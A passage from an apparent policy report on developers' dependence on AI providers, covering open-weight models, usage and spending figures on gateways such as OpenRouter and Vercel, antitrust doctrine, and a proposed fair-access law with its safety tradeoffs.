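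A developer of open models can also change its licence. Ramzanali and Rajan note that Meta's Llama licence required the model's heaviest users to sign agreements, which Meta could in theory have used to treat some customers worse than others. New terms normally apply only to new models, so a firm already using a model could keep its copy on the old terms, but it might have to choose between an ageing model and a worse licence.

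Finally, relying on open models currently means relying mostly on China. Seven of the ten most-used developers of open-weight models on OpenRouter are Chinese, and those seven account for 83% of the tokens that open-weight models process there, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). An order from Beijing could stop the next release, and an American ban on Chinese models would force an insurer to stop using one even though the file on its server still worked. American alternatives are much less popular. Amazon's new Ergo processed 2.5 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week to 7 December, compared with 77.8 trillion for the leading DeepSeek model, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*.

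### Meta's changes of course

In July 2024, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, which was then close to the frontier. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued at the time that open source was the way forward for AI, but less than two years later the company stopped releasing the weights of its best model.

Meta released Muse Spark, its first new model in a year according to *Life After Llama*, in April 2026 and kept the weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg promised open-source models later in the Muse family. The first, Muse Glimmer, came on 10 August. According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), it was a group of models small enough for a laptop, and Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay with it arguing that a handful of companies shouldn't control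 powerful AI.

Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reported that Meta had given the model extra safety training and judged it to be within the limits of the company's own risk framework. But *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Meta already had a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it wants to keep proprietary. Meta's approach is now much the same as that of OpenAI and Google.

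A firm that built its product on Llama 4 in spring 2025 kept its copy of the model, but it waited about 16 months for another open model from Meta while closed models kept improving. It could have switched to an open model from Alibaba or Mistral, but that would have been about as hard as leaving a closed provider.

According to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, Meta apparently closed its models to try to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, then returned to open release because the cost of running AI had surged and businesses wanted more control. If that is right, Meta could close its models again when the market changes. No developer of open-weight models has to release its next model openly, and the low prices that attract customers also leave less money to train later models.

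### How much developers use open models

Open models now process most of the tokens on the two gateways that publish detailed figures, but they account for a much smaller share of spending.

| Customers | Period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | May to September 2025 | About 20% | About 4% |
| OpenRouter | Late November 2026 | 78% | Just over 25% |
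| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| American businesses (Menlo Ventures) | Year to September 2026 | 19% | 4% |

The 2025 figures come from research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, which MIT Sloan summarises. Vercel's August figures come from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). Open models' share of Vercel's tokens had passed 70% by October, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

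Price explains most of the difference between open models' share of tokens and their share of spending. Judging by late November's figures, a token from a closed model costs roughly ten times as much on OpenRouter as one from an open model. But customers pay more for better open models. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models on Vercel, and accounted for nearly all of the rise in open models' share of spending in July.

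Token counts also exaggerate how much work a model does, because AI agents send it the same text many times. An agent handling an insurance claim may resend the whole file at every step. In October, the average agent request on OpenRouter contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for accounts that behaved like people. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and stored. On OpenRouter, new input costs nearly 8 times as much as stored input, and output costs 28 times as much. So a cheap open model that repeatedly processes long files can handle an enormous number of tokens and bring in very little revenue.

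The gateways' customers aren't typical. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated that OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market, and Nagle told MIT Sloan that it attracts people more willing to use open models. Many large companies buy directly from a provider or through their usual cloud company. Menlo Ventures' 19% is therefore a better guide to American businesses in general, while OpenRouter's 78% shows what developers choose when switching is easy.

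Neither measure shows how many developers could cope with losing access to a closed model. But spending shows where customers think a closed model is worth several times the price of an open one, and those customers have the most to lose if its provider acts against their interests.

### Using several providers

A developer that uses a gateway connects its program to the gateway once. Each request includes the name of a model, and the gateway converts the request into the right format, forwards it and returns the answer. If a provider is down, the gateway can try the next model on the developer's list. The developer can also send easy requests to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive one. High-volume applications use more than 30 models on average, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*.

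The gateway costs little. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* puts OpenRouter's fee at roughly 5%, so the letter-drafting firm would pay about $500 on a monthly bill of $10,000. The firm could connect to a different model by changing one line, but it would still have to adapt its prompts and tests, despite Vercel's claim that switching is "a one-line change, so nothing locks a customer in".

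Developers on Vercel often change models. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in five changed at least a quarter of their mix of models. Some of this was probably new work rather than existing products switching models. Vercel found, for instance, that Kimi K3 mostly attracted new traffic and took little from Moonshot's older models. When Claude Fable 5 returned in July, its traffic recovered to almost exactly its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it hadn't used it before the shutdown. Many of the original users may have moved to other models, although some had probably only been trying it in its first three days.

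The firm can do the work of switching in advance by sending, say, one letter in twenty to a second model and keeping its prompts up to date for both. It then knows that the second model works and can credibly threaten to leave if its main provider raises the price. It should also keep a direct account with each provider, because the gateway, like a provider, can break down or close the firm's account.

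Using several providers won't help a developer that all of them exclude. For now, a company that breaches Anthropic's ban on competing products can still go to OpenAI or Google. But Brookings points out that all three are entering the same market for business software and might all enforce exclusions. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing on a boycott but generally lets each adopt the same policy independently.

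A second supplier is useful if it is unlikely to fail for the same reason as the first. Using two American APIs protects a firm against one company's decision, but perhaps not against an order from the US government. Brookings sees Chinese open-weight models as a way around a blockade by American providers. Running one with a European host would protect the firm from more dangers than adding a third American API.

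### Why antitrust law rarely helps

American antitrust law usually lets a company refuse to sell to its competitors, even if it has a monopoly. The leading case is Verizon v. Trinko, which the Supreme Court decided in 2004. Verizon owned the local telephone network in New York, and a telecoms law required it to share parts of the network with competitors. A customer of one competitor, AT&T, claimed that Verizon had deliberately handled its rivals' orders badly to keep customers away from them.

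The Court held that this didn't break antitrust law, whatever Verizon owed under the telecoms law. It reasoned that companies might invest less if they had to share what they built, and that judges are badly placed to set the terms of sharing. Another reason not to intervene was that a regulator was already enforcing Verizon's duties, but API customers have no such regulator.

The Court left room for a few exceptions. In the 1985 Aspen Skiing case, a company that owned three of a resort's four ski mountains lost because it had stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and had refused to sell that owner lift tickets for its mountains, even at full price. Windsurf's situation was similar in that Anthropic ended an existing relationship with a customer willing to pay. But Windsurf would have had to show that Anthropic had monopoly power or was close to getting it, which would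 have been hard because OpenAI and Google sold comparable models. Anthropic could also have argued that it had a legitimate reason not to supply a company that its main rival was about to buy.

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped large digital platforms from favouring their own products. A Senate committee approved the bill in 2022, but the full Senate never voted on it. Ramzanali and Rajan think it would probably have covered AI models, but only after two federal agencies jointly designated a provider's service. Brookings considers such a law unlikely in the current political climate.

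The European Union already has similar rules. Its Digital Markets Act bars companies that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers from favouring their own products or discriminating over access to their platforms. The Act covers only listed types of service, such as search engines, app stores and operating systems. It could apply to Google if the company favoured Gemini in search results or on Android phones, but it doesn't clearly cover the sale of Gemini through an API. Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the Commission recently decided not to extend the Act to generative AI services.

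Ordinary EU competition law may help more. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to make another company's app work with Android Auto, its system for car screens. The court held that a dominant company that has opened a platform to outside developers can break the law by refusing one of them, even if the app could survive without the platform. The company may still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security. A developer would first have to prove that its AI provider was dominant, and it could run out of money before the case ended.

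### A duty to treat similar customers alike

Ramzanali and Rajan, writing for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, propose a law specifically for AI providers. They base its main rule on the Communications Act of 1934, which barred telephone companies from discriminating unreasonably. A provider could not unreasonably discriminate between similar customers in price, speed, rate limits, reliability or access to model versions. It would also have to treat its own applications, and those of companies it invests in, like everyone else's.

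The draft would also ban providers from charging customers for switching models, using private information about a customer's business to compete with that customer, or giving their partners priority when computing power is scarce. Providers would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service. They could still sell faster service at a higher price, as long as they offered the same terms to similar customers.

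This would address what happened to Windsurf fairly directly. Ramzanali and Rajan say it would have prevented Anthropic from curtailing Windsurf's access. It would also make secret throttling riskier, since a regulator could compare the provider's response times for its own application and a competitor's.

The rule would do much less about prices. If Anthropic doubled its API price for everyone, Claude Code would have to pay the new price too, but Anthropic would be paying itself. To detect a price squeeze, a regulator would need to check whether Claude Code could make a profit if it actually had to bear the price Cursor pays. Telecoms regulators have used tests like this, but the tests require data on the provider's internal costs and a way to divide those costs between the model and the application. The draft doesn't include such a test.

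### When a safety ban helps the provider's own product

Suppose a startup sells a penetration-testing tool built on a closed model, and the model's provider sells a similar one. The provider discovers that one of the startup's customers has used the startup's tool to break into a hospital's computers. It suspends the startup's whole account, and many of the startup's other customers switch to the provider's tool. The provider may have acted honestly, but it would have done the same thing if it had wanted to destroy a competitor.

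Ramzanali and Rajan intend their law to exempt action against illegal activity and security risks. But their draft says that nothing in the law shall "require" a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this means a provider doesn't have to stop attackers, not that it may cut off a customer to stop them. Congress could easily correct the wording, but would still have to decide how much proof a provider needs before cutting off a customer.

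An investigator could check whether the provider had suspended other customers for similar misuse, and whether its own tool had stayed on sale while people misused it in the same way. The investigator could also check whether the provider could have blocked the one abuser and left the startup's account open, much as Anthropic blocked xAI in January but let Cursor keep using Claude.

The best rule would probably let a provider suspend a developer's access immediately and require it to justify the decision soon afterwards, because an attack can do serious damage within hours. A provider that sells a competing product should have to show a regulator its evidence in confidence within a few days, and restore access or pay compensation if the evidence is weak. The developer might still lose customers during those days, so it would be wise to keep a second provider as well. Large penalties could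 also make providers hesitate to ban real attackers, so the law should punish dishonest suspensions much more heavily than honest mistakes.

### What each remedy does to safety

Publishing weights is the only one of these remedies that permanently puts a model beyond the control of whoever built it. This isn't a serious problem for many developers, because a modest model is good enough for their work. Companies that sell programming tools are in a harder position, since an open model strong enough to help them compete with their suppliers would probably also be good at hacking. If a government blocked dangerous open models, the developers who compete most directly with closed providers would therefore have weaker alternatives to those providers' models.

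Using several providers adds little risk, since each can keep its own filters, logs and account bans. But it can make misuse harder to notice. An attacker can split a job between providers so that none sees all of it, and a provider may know less about a user who arrives through a gateway than about a direct customer.

A fair-access law would reduce developers' dependence without anyone publishing weights, but it would leave the provider and its government in control of access. The Vanderbilt draft expressly lets providers comply with government orders, so it wouldn't have helped anyone when Claude Fable 5 went offline.

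The draft's main safety risk is that it could make it harder to limit early access to dangerous models. It requires providers to offer access to model versions fairly, but Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. A security company left off the list could argue that it was just as trustworthy as those on it. The law would need to permit limited releases of dangerous models, while requiring providers to publish their selection criteria and forbidding them to exclude a company merely for being a competitor.
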